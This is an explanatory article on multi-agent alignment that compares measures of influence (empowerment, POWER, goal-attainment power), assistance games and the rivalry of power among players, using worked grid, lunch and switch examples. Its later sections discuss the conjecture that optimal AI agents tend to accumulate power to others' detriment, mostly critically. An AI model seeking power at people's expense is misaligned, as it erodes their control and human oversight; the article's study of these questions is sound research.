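# General-sum multi-agent alignment: when one agent's gain in influence is another's loss

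## The basic concepts of games, influence and assistance

General-sum multi-agent alignment is the study of how AI systems should act when several people share an environment with them and want partly different things. Most alignment research treats a simpler case, in which one system serves one user and no one else is considered. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call that framing insufficient because personal assistants increasingly work in places shared with other people. The field uses game theory to describe what people want, and information theory and reinforcement learning to describe what they are able to bring about. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

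### The corridor

Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes that can block people's way. The example below simplifies this to a single box.

Ana and Ben work along the same corridor, and an assistant decides where to put a large box. If the box is at Ben's end, Ana can reach four rooms and Ben only one. If it is at Ana's end, these numbers are reversed. If it is in the middle, each can reach two rooms. Some versions of the building also have a side niche, and if the box is there, each can reach three.

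A useful measure of a person's options is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms, counted in bits. Each doubling of the options adds one bit, and a person with a single room has zero bits.

| Where the box stands | Rooms (Ana, Ben) | Bits (Ana, Ben) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's end | 4, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Ana's end | 1, 4 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Niche | 3, 3 | 1.58, 1.58 | 3.17 |

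Without the niche the total is 2 bits wherever the box goes, so whatever Ana gains Ben loses. With the niche the total can grow, and both people do better than they did with the box in the middle. The fixed total owes something to the logarithm, though. A plain count of rooms comes to five, five and four for the first three placements, which would make the even split look wasteful. (Whether anyone should add up different people's influence in the first place is a separate dispute.)

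### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choices help decide the outcome. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which the player may have to act. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. AI researchers usually call a strategy a policy and the payoff at a single moment a reward.

Ana and Ben each decide, without consulting the other, whether to eat lunch in the east room or the west room. Ana has a question for Ben and hopes to run into him, while Ben hopes to eat in peace. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

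| | Ben: east | Ben: west |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: east | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ana: west | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two payoffs add up to 1 in every cell, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting half a point from every payoff would bring the total to zero and make the game zero-sum, without giving either player a reason to act differently.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could gain by changing their own while the others keep theirs. In this game, no fixed choice of rooms is an equilibrium, because Ben would gain by switching if they were in the same room, and Ana would gain by switching if they were in different rooms. Strategies can also involve chance, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses a room by tossing a fair coin and scores half a point on average.

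Now let Ben want the meeting as much as Ana does.

| | Ben: east | Ben: west |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: east | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: west | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Although their interests agree perfectly, Ana and Ben can still end up eating alone, because both going east and both going west are equilibria, and each player may act on a different one.

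In the last version they both want to meet, but Ana likes the light in the east room and Ben likes the coffee in the west.

| | Ben: east | Ben: west |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: east | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: west | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The payoffs add up to 3 in some cells and 0 in others. A general-sum game is one whose payoffs need not add up to a fixed total. In this one, as is typical, the players share some interests but not others, since both want to meet but they disagree about where. Besides the two equilibria in which they always meet, there is a third in which each player goes to their own favourite room two times out of three. They then miss each other more often than they meet, and each can expect only two thirds of a point, which is less than the full point a player gets by meeting in the other's favourite room.

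Strictly speaking, "general-sum" covers every game, whether or not the payoffs add up to a constant. In practice, people use the term for games that mix shared and conflicting interests. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, describes a spectrum from common-payoff games to constant-sum games, and most dealings between people fall in between.

### Influence as information

Payoffs measure how good an outcome is for a person, but not how much that person influenced it. Researchers have proposed several measures of influence. The measures below all apply to one person at a time and treat everyone else, including the assistant, as part of the environment.

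*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed that a single quantity underlies many of the things that animals and people seek. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Counting the available actions would measure these options badly, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated acting as signalling. An agent sends a signal into the world through its actions and later receives it, more or less garbled, through its senses. They measured the agent's control by how much of the signal survives.

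The unit comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty. Suppose Ben knows only that Ana is in one of four rooms, each equally likely. Two yes-or-no questions will find her, and his uncertainty, or entropy, is 2 bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the general formula is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let A be the door Ana heads for and S the room she is in a minute later. Then

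$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the room that remains once Ben has seen the door. If Ana heads for each of four doors equally often and all the doors work, H(S) is 2 bits, nothing remains uncertain after the door, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the building were a fairground contraption that dropped her in a random room whichever door she took, the door would tell Ben nothing about the room and the mutual information would be zero.

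This figure depends on Ana's habits as well as on the building. Empowerment takes her habits out, by using the largest value over all the ways in which she might spread her choices:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a later introduction also titled *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance it reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The bits in the corridor table are therefore empowerment, provided that Ana has enough steps to get to a room, and somebody has to choose the number of steps. The original definition also leaves out effects the agent could never perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never sense the result, it adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon might notice it. The work on assistants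 discussed here mostly replaces the agent's senses with the state of the world.

### Effective empowerment

A maximum over everything Ana might do is hard to estimate from watching what she does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore drops the maximum and computes the mutual information under the policies that the person and the assistant really follow, then adds up the values over time, with later moments counting for less. This is effective empowerment. In the version of Yang and colleagues, for a stretch of H steps starting in state s,

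$$E^{H}(s;\pi_A) = I(A_{0:H-1};\,S_H \mid S_0 = s).$$

Here the A terms are Ana's actions during the stretch, the last S is the state at its end, and π_A is the assistant's policy.

Effective empowerment can be much lower than empowerment. Suppose all four rooms are open to Ana, but she goes to the same one on nine days out of ten and divides the remaining days evenly among the other three. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her effective empowerment is 0.63 bits. If she always went to the same room, it would fall to zero, even though all four were still open to her. Yang and colleagues, who call effective empowerment simply "empowerment", illustrate it with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They suggest that the key holder scores higher even without choosing to leave. This is true of the maximum, but the key doesn't raise the holder's effective empowerment under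 a policy that never uses it.

Effective empowerment is useful because it is computable and because a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* ties it to payoffs. If a person acts roughly rationally on goals spread evenly over all possible states, every state stays reachable, and the horizon is long enough, then raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The even spread of goals is a strong assumption. Judging by her nine days out of ten, Ana's goals are far from evenly spread.

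### POWER and goal-attainment power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead of signals. They ask how well an agent could do, on average, over the many things it might want. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. For each R there is a best achievable total V*, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Their measure, written in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word, is

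$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer change that state. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into something like an average reward per step.

Ana's POWER is easy to compute if each room has a payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1, and she sees the draws, walks to the best room within reach and stays there. It is the expected highest payoff among the rooms she can reach, which is k/(k+1) for k rooms, or 1/2 for one room and 4/5 for four. By this measure, the three placements without the niche no longer give the same total. Ana's and Ben's POWER adds up to 1.30 with the box at either end and 1.33 with the box in the middle, so whether the corridor holds a fixed amount of influence depends on how influence is measured.

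POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the average gives all its weight to a reward for being in a dead end, the dead end has maximal POWER. If the only goal Ana could have were to be in the room that the box confines her to, confining her there would not reduce her POWER.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, return to bits but keep the goals. A goal g is simply a set of states in which a person would count it as achieved. For each goal they compute a number C between 0 and 1, the chance that the person attains it. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected C of the next state times a discount for the delay, and it is zero if the story has ended without the goal. Goal-attainment power is then

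$$\text{power}(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta>1.$$

Most of this form follows from conditions they impose on the measure. The logarithm comes from requiring that a person's total power in two unconnected situations be the sum of their power in each. The exponent ζ (zeta) comes from a preference for reliability, since they consider someone who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If Ana can attain k goals for sure, every C is 1 and the result is the logarithm of k, as for empowerment.

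### Where the measures disagree

In the table below, Ana's possible goals are the rooms, delay carries no penalty, and ζ is 2. Effective empowerment assumes the habits described above, with nine in ten attempts made at a favourite room and the rest spread evenly over the others.

| Ana's situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | POWER | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room, for certain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
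| Two rooms, free choice | 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three rooms, free choice | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Four rooms, free choice | 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Two rooms, ends up in the wrong one 1 time in 10 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Four rooms, lands in one at random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −2 |

Noise affects the measures differently. When Ana can choose between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, her empowerment falls by almost half, because her choice carries much less information about where she ends up. POWER hardly changes, because she still gets the better room nine times out of ten and the worse one has some value. Goal-attainment power lies between them, though POWER is in different units, so only the direction of change is comparable.

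In the bottom row, a person whom chance sends to any of four rooms has the same empowerment and POWER as a person stuck in one room, but 2 bits less goal-attainment power. Heitzig and Potham interpret the negative figure to mean that the person is powerless and nature is all-powerful. They recommend ζ = 2 because total randomness then lies as far below zero as total control lies above it. This choice is convenient but not forced, and with ζ = 3 the last entry would be −4. Their full definition keeps the measure from going negative by requiring that the person's current state belong to some goal. The table, like their one-shot examples, leaves Ana's starting point out of her goals, so the measure can be negative.

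Timing can matter even without noise. Suppose Ana spends each morning in one of two rooms and each afternoon in one of two others. In one building her morning room determines her afternoon room, and in a second building she can choose again after lunch. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether the horizon is noon or evening, because she can reach two rooms each time. Yet she has more control over her day in the second building. With random payoffs for the four rooms, the best total she can expect is about 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second, and POWER reflects differences of this kind. Turner and colleagues use a pair of environments with the same structure to argue that empowerment misses control over the path. They concede that measuring the information that actions carry into whole trajectories might fix this.

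POWER also has a problem, which they acknowledge. Some choice of ticket wins the lottery, so a measure that assumes the best policy counts every ticket buyer as having the power to win. Empowerment has the same problem, because it counts a room behind a keypad as reachable even by somebody who doesn't know the code. Their solution is to replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, an agent faces five possible end states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number. With Ana's random payoffs, an agent acting blindly would score 1/2, one that knew how to reach the other three would score 3/4, and one that knew everything would score 5/6.

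Goal-attainment power starts from a model of how people really behave, so it includes such limits from the start. As a result, more options can leave a person with less power. Heitzig and Potham find that if Ana picks her intended room less dependably as the list grows, there is a list length that gives her the most power. For a moderately careful chooser (β = 2 in their model of imperfect choice, with ζ = 2), that length is about six rooms, which give her 1.09 bits. Twenty rooms give her only 0.65 bits, although her empowerment would rise to 4.3 bits.

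Suppose a porter reads Ana's diary every morning and wheels her to the room she most wants, whatever she does herself. She gets what she wants just as often as if she had walked, but her empowerment is zero because her actions make no difference. Single-agent POWER cannot represent this porter, since its environment does not respond to what the agent wants. Stavrianos extends POWER to several players, and there the best possible case is a team that serves the agent's every wish. If Ana absent-mindedly leans towards the room she wants before the porter sets off, a record of her movements will predict her destination perfectly, and the naive mutual information will be high even though she has no influence. Salge and colleagues avoid this error by computing empowerment from interventions, asking where Ana would end up if one *made* her lean the other way.

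Goal-attainment power is wrong in the opposite direction when a less attentive porter wheels Ana through all four rooms on a fixed round. She attains each of the four goals at some point, so with negligible discounting she scores close to 2 bits for a tour she cannot alter. More specific goals, such as being in the kitchen at noon, would expose the difference, but the score would then depend on how someone chose the goals. This may be the most important disagreement for anyone asking whether an assistant has taken control away from a person. Yang and colleagues stress that a state can stay accessible to a person even when only other agents provide the access.

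### The assistance game

An assistant can raise Ana's influence without knowing what she wants, whereas in the older approach the assistant has to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The human is the principal, the person on whose behalf the robot acts. A parameter θ fixes what the principal values. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the reward that θ determines. The robot learns the human's tastes without adopting them, so if it learns that the human wants coffee, it should bring the human coffee and not want any for itself.

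An assistance game is therefore a common-payoff game, so the players' interests don't clash. Things can still go wrong, partly because the robot does not know θ at first, and partly because several pairs of policies may be equally good and the players may fail to coordinate on one, as Ana and Ben could at lunch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast assistance games with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employee has desires of their own. Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

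Their small example shows how teaching arises. A human wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human acts first and can make two items in any mix. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way infers only that θ exceeds one half, guesses about 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04 on their own output, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554. In general, doing what an expert would do alone is not the best way to teach.

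The message works only if the robot knows that the human is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes more generally that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, because what an action reveals depends partly on what the human would have done had θ been different. But θ is the only hidden information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes these games far easier to solve than cooperative games with private information usually are.

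Assistance games remained so hard that for years researchers solved only toy versions, with about ten or fewer possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles roughly 10^400 possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated play and gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to each learn a near-optimal policy, measured against a fixed fraction of the best joint policy's reward.

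A bigger algorithm does not answer the complaint that the model assumes too much, namely that the principal has a settled payoff function and that behaviour reveals it. Heitzig and Potham doubt both assumptions, and note that human goals change. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, and only looks after their power, could be useful as well as safe. This remains to be shown. The objection is that, in the corridor example, an assistant that keeps four rooms open for Ana has still not fetched her coffee. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant, as it learns, gives more weight to the goals that seem more likely.

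With Ana as the only principal, neither scheme gives Ben's interests any weight of their own. If she might want any of the four rooms, the box belongs at Ben's end, and shutting him in counts as a loss only if she minds. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot acts for several people at once, which raises different difficulties.

### Conflict over payoffs and conflict over influence

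Two people are in conflict over payoffs when an outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, and in conflict over influence when a change that lets one determine more leaves the other able to determine less. Yang and colleagues track payoffs and influence separately in their grid worlds, giving each simulated person a point for every goal reached and estimating empowerment on its own. The corridor shows why measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

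In the building without the niche, suppose Ana and Ben care only that somebody waters a plant, which is in a room that at least one of them can reach wherever the box stands. Their payoffs are identical in every outcome. They still have only 2 bits to divide, and a box at Ben's end gives Ana both. This doesn't matter to Ben as long as he cares only about the plant. But if he and Ana want different things next week, the box's position will already determine which of them can act.

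In the reverse case, the players' payoffs conflict but their influence does not. Suppose Ana and Ben play hide-and-seek in the building with the niche, and both can enter the same rooms. Ana gets 1 if they end up in the same room and Ben gets 1 if they do not, so their payoffs always add up to 1. With the box in the middle, there are two rooms to choose from. In equilibrium both players choose at random, and each wins half the time. Moving the box into the niche opens a third room to both, so each gains 0.58 bits of control over where they go. But Ben now has one more place to hide, and Ana's chance of finding him drops from a half to a third.

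## Constant-sum games, where one player's gain in power is another's loss

In hide-and-seek, both players gained bits at once, but POWER behaves differently once it takes an opponent into account. In 2021 Stavrianos, working with Alex Turner, who had led the work on the single-agent measure, defined POWER for several players. He proved that in a constant-sum game the players' total POWER is never less than the constant, and equals it only when each player responds optimally to the others.

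### POWER among other players

In a game that people play only once, the other players' actions limit what a player can do. Turner and Stavrianos's definition of power holds the others' strategies fixed, whatever they are, and takes the best the player could do against them. Turner had first thought of measuring what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts.

The setting is a Bayesian game. Chance gives each player a private type, drawn from a joint distribution that everyone knows. All players then act at once, and player i receives a reward r_i that depends on their own type t_i and on the list a of everybody's actions. A type can stand for a goal, so the same actions may be worth different amounts to a player on different days. A strategy σ_i specifies what the player does for each type, possibly with some randomness. If σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except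 i, then the expected reward of an action is

$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big],$$

averaged over the types the others might have, given t_i, and over the actions they would then take. A player's POWER is the expected reward of the best action, averaged over the player's own types:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

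Suppose that on half the days Ana has a question for Ben and gets a payoff of 1 if she runs into him at lunch. On the other days she wants quiet and gets 1 if she doesn't. If Ben eats in the east room three days out of four, she can go east when she has a question and west when she doesn't, so her POWER is 0.75. If he picks a room by tossing a coin, it is 0.5. Her POWER doesn't depend on where she actually goes, because the formula doesn't include her own strategy.

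### The theorem and its proof

In a constant-sum Bayesian game, the total reward c is the same for every combination of types as well as actions. The theorem is that in such a game

$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)\ \ge\ c,$$

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes five lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma) &= \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big] && (1)\\
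&\ge \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\big[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big] && (2)\\
&= \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big] && (3)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\Big[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\Big] && (4)\\
&= c. && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 is the definition. Line 2 replaces each player's best action with the actions their strategy picks, which can't increase the value because an average can't exceed a maximum. Line 3 expands f, which leaves each player's ordinary expected reward when everyone follows their strategy. Line 4 swaps the order of the sum and the average. Only line 5 requires the game to be constant-sum.

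Line 2 is also the only place where the total can drop. It doesn't drop in a Nash equilibrium, because each player, whatever their type, chooses only actions that are best against the others' strategies.

With two players, the constant-sum condition allows goals to vary only if they always change together. If Ana's type changed and Ben's didn't, Ben's reward for any given pair of actions would stay the same, and because the total is fixed, Ana's would too. In the lunch example, Ben would have to want quiet on exactly the days when Ana has a question, and company on all the others. Averaging over many possible goals, which distinguishes POWER from a plain payoff, makes very little difference here, so an example with one goal per player leaves out almost nothing.

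### Matching pennies

Ana and Ben each lay down a coin. Ana wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they don't. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so the constant sum c is 0.

If both always play heads, Ana wins every round and her POWER is 1. Ben's POWER is also 1, because he would win every round if he switched to tails while she kept playing heads. Their POWER sums to 2. If both choose by tossing fair coins, neither can do better than break even, so each has a POWER of 0 and the sum is 0.

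For the cases in between, suppose Ana plays heads with probability p and Ben plays heads with probability q. Then Ana's POWER is |2q − 1| and Ben's is |2p − 1|, so each player's POWER measures how predictable the other is.

| Ana plays heads | Ben plays heads | Expected payoff (Ana, Ben) | POWER (Ana, Ben) | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 75% | always | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 |
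| 50% | always | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 |
| always | 60% | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, 1 | 1.2 |

The surplus in the top row comes from counting Ben's mistake twice. Playing heads instead of tails loses him 2 points a round, and those points go to Ana. They count toward her POWER because she can collect them as long as he keeps playing heads, and toward his because he could stop. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess, either of whom could win with the best replies to the other's actual play, though they can't both win.

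### Scarcity as players improve

Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. At equilibrium no surplus remains, so one player can have more POWER only if another has less. This fits an earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

Whether total POWER falls as players improve depends on what counts as improving. In a two-player game with one goal each, Ben's POWER is c minus the worst payoff Ana's strategy could leave her with, so it falls exactly when she becomes harder to exploit. But Ana can also do better against a particular opponent while becoming easier to exploit. In the last two rows of the table, Ben leans slightly towards heads. When Ana notices and switches from a fair coin to always playing heads, her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2, but Ben could now beat her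 every time, and total POWER rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Stavrianos suggested in a comment that improving your actions doesn't change your own POWER and reduces your opponents'. The first part is always true, but the second is false here. The theorem identifies where total POWER is lowest, but doesn't establish whether players who learn from each other will approach that minimum steadily, or at all.

With two players, POWER is divided the same way at every equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on game-playing AI, explains that a given player gets the same payoff at every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and this payoff is called the game's value. This is not true with three players. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, those two share a cake equally. Otherwise, all three share it equally. Any pair naming each other is an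 equilibrium, in which each of the two has a POWER of one half and the third player has none. The total is always one cake, but the theorem doesn't determine which player gets nothing.

### Is it obvious?

Adam Shimi, another researcher, was underwhelmed. He commented on Stavrianos's post that the result was a clean formal statement of something pretty obvious, namely that when one person plays a constant-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want.

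Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant however people played, and hadn't believed the theorem at first. He was pleased to have a proof, using the same kind of power as the single-agent results, of the old intuition that when goals conflict, one person's gain in power must eventually be someone else's loss. Shimi then reread the argument and found the source of the confusion. POWER is how well a player could do if nobody else changed anything, but it is easy to misread as the player's chance of winning. Shimi came to like the result a little more, but pointed out that anyone using the definition has to find out the other players' strategies, which is hard.

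Turner's first guess was reasonable, because it is true of the definition he had rejected. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) discusses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that in a two-player constant-sum game, the amounts the players can guarantee themselves against each other's best efforts add up to exactly the constant, regardless of how they are actually playing.

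Shimi could have pressed the objection harder, because people who build game-playing programs already used this quantity. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for such research, adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response and calls the sum NashConv. In a constant-sum game, NashConv equals total POWER minus c. In two-player games, researchers call it exploitability, sometimes after dividing it by two. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) lists uses going back to 2011 and notes that it is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. Stavrianos and Turner therefore added the interpretation as power to two-player mathematics that already existed.

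Daniel Kokotajlo, also in the comments, disliked that interpretation because total POWER is greater when everybody plays worse. He proposed counting only a player's share of the total. Turner thought it misleading to force a quantity that varies into a constant sum. Shares can also change when the same amount is added to every payoff, even though this doesn't affect how anyone should play. In the third row of the table, Ana has all the POWER, but adding one point to every payoff makes the figures 2 and 1, so her share drops to two thirds.

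### Outside constant-sum games

In any game, total POWER is at least the total expected payoff, with equality at equilibrium, because only the last line of the proof uses the constant. Stavrianos notes in a side project, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021), that each player's POWER at equilibrium is their expected payoff. Conflict over POWER at equilibrium is therefore conflict over payoffs. In hide-and-seek, opening the niche lowers Ana's POWER from a half to a third and raises Ben's from a half to two thirds.

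In a general-sum game, total POWER can differ between equilibria. One example is the lunch game in which Ana and Ben want to meet but prefer different rooms. When they always meet in the east room, Ana's POWER is 2 and Ben's is 1, and these figures are reversed in the west room. In the third equilibrium, they often miss each other, and each has a POWER of only two thirds. Moving from there to either room increases POWER for both, while moving from one room to the other transfers one point between them. When a commenter asked whether scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos called it a conjecture. The lunch game shows that it is false as a strict rule, though he wrote only that gains "tend" to come at someone's expense.

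He and Turner also conjectured that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of what each would have if everyone else did what that player wanted. In the lunch game where Ana and Ben care only about meeting, that would give each a POWER of 1. They reach this if both always go east. But if both toss coins, which is also an equilibrium, each has a POWER of only 1/2. The conjecture can therefore hold only for certain strategies, which he and Turner did not specify.

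POWER also leaves out the ability to commit to a move. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner set this kind of power aside as out of scope. A game from Conitzer shows the error this omission causes in POWER. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
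|---|---|---|
| Ana: up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ana: down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they move at the same time, up is better for Ana whatever Ben does, so he goes left and each gets 1. If Ana can commit to down before he moves, he goes right and she gets 2. She can get almost 2.5 by committing to a lottery that picks down slightly more than half the time. Her POWER when Ben goes right is 3, because up would then give her 3, but he goes right only because she has given up the option of playing up. Leaving out commitment is harmless in two-player constant-sum games, since Conitzer shows that the best mixed strategy to commit to is the same as an equilibrium strategy.

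The lack of sequential play matters more for AI safety. In a game played once, nobody can seek POWER, because a player's own strategy has no effect on that player's POWER. Gathering resources now to use later takes at least two moves. The theorem therefore can't support the conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, which Turner and colleagues made in their paper on single-agent POWER. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that they offered no extended argument for it. Turner has since added a warning to his copy of Stavrianos's post that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying an AI's goals. The proof is unaffected, but knowing how developers rewarded a system in training is not enough to determine its payoffs.

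Nobody appears to have extended the theorem to general-sum games. Stavrianos tried within months, in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), but proposed only a candidate measure of how aligned the players are and left its connection to POWER open. Later work on a human and a faster-learning AI uses a different version of POWER and relies on simulations.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves open the question of when power is rivalrous. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that if any one of them asked for something else, the rest would go along. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and stop deferring.

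## How two agents' actions interfere with each other's control

Two people can get in each other's way even if they want the same things, because both act on the same object. Information theory can describe this interference without using payoffs.

### Two switches, one light

Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and is on when exactly one switch is up (an exclusive-or rule). Ana sets the downstairs switch and Ben sets the upstairs one, at the same moment and without seeing each other.

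If Ben never touches his switch, Ana decides whether the light is on, so she has 1 bit of control. If he sets it by tossing a coin, the light is on half the time whatever she does, so she has no control. She has 0.53 bits if his switch is up one time in ten and 0.19 bits if it is up one time in four. When both toss coins, neither has any control alone, but the two switches together still determine the light. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, uses the term "synergy" for the amount by which joint control exceeds the sum of the individual contributions.

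The rivalry disappears if each switch has its own light. A dial that shows how many switches are up, from 0 to 2, lies between these cases.

| What the switches control | One person's bits if the other holds still | One person's bits if both toss coins | The pair's bits if both toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A dial counting raised switches | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two separate lights | 1 | 1 | 2 |

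If Ana and Ben both leave the shared light alone, either of them could control it, so each has 1 bit of empowerment, although the light can carry only 1 bit in total. Like the extra POWER in matching pennies, the surplus exists only while they leave it unused. If each tries to maximise their own bits, any pair of strategies in which at least one of them tosses a fair coin is an equilibrium. The other may hold still, in which case the coin-tosser gets the whole bit, or also toss a coin, in which case neither gets anything.

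### The multiple-access channel

Communication engineers know this problem from radio, where two phones may transmit to the same mast. They call two senders with one receiver a multiple-access channel. Let A and B be the senders' choices, made independently, and S what the receiver observes. The rates r at which the two can send information reliably must satisfy

$$r_A \le I(A;S\mid B),\qquad r_B \le I(B;S\mid A),\qquad r_A+r_B \le I(A,B;S).$$

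The capacity region consists of the pairs of rates that some choice of strategies can achieve, together with mixtures of those pairs over time. Ahlswede and Liao established it in the early 1970s, according to *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012).

The limit on r_A is how much Ana could send if the receiver already knew Ben's choice. The sum is limited because the receiver cannot learn more about both choices together than S contains. For the shared light, all three limits are 1 bit, so once the senders use the full bit, Ana can send more only if Ben sends that much less. For separate lights, the sum can reach 2 bits, so the limit on the sum adds no restriction beyond the individual limits.

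With the dial, Ana can send 1 bit per round while Ben sends half a bit. Ben repeats himself enough for the receiver to work out his message while treating Ana's switch as noise. The receiver then subtracts Ben's switch setting from the dial reading to get Ana's exactly. The two can swap roles, but they can't both send a full bit. Control is rivalrous to the extent that the most they can send together is less than the total of what each could send alone.

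### What coordination can add

In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked what two agents gain from a signal that both can see before acting. On the staircase, the signal could be the date. On odd days Ben holds still and Ana sets the light, and on even days they swap, so each averages half a bit. Without a signal, the best Ana and Ben could do was give one of them the whole bit or share much less than a bit.

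But the signal can't raise the total above 1 bit if the information already in the signal doesn't count as Ana and Ben's. Once the date is known, they choose independently, so the 1-bit limit holds on every date, and an average over dates can't exceed it.

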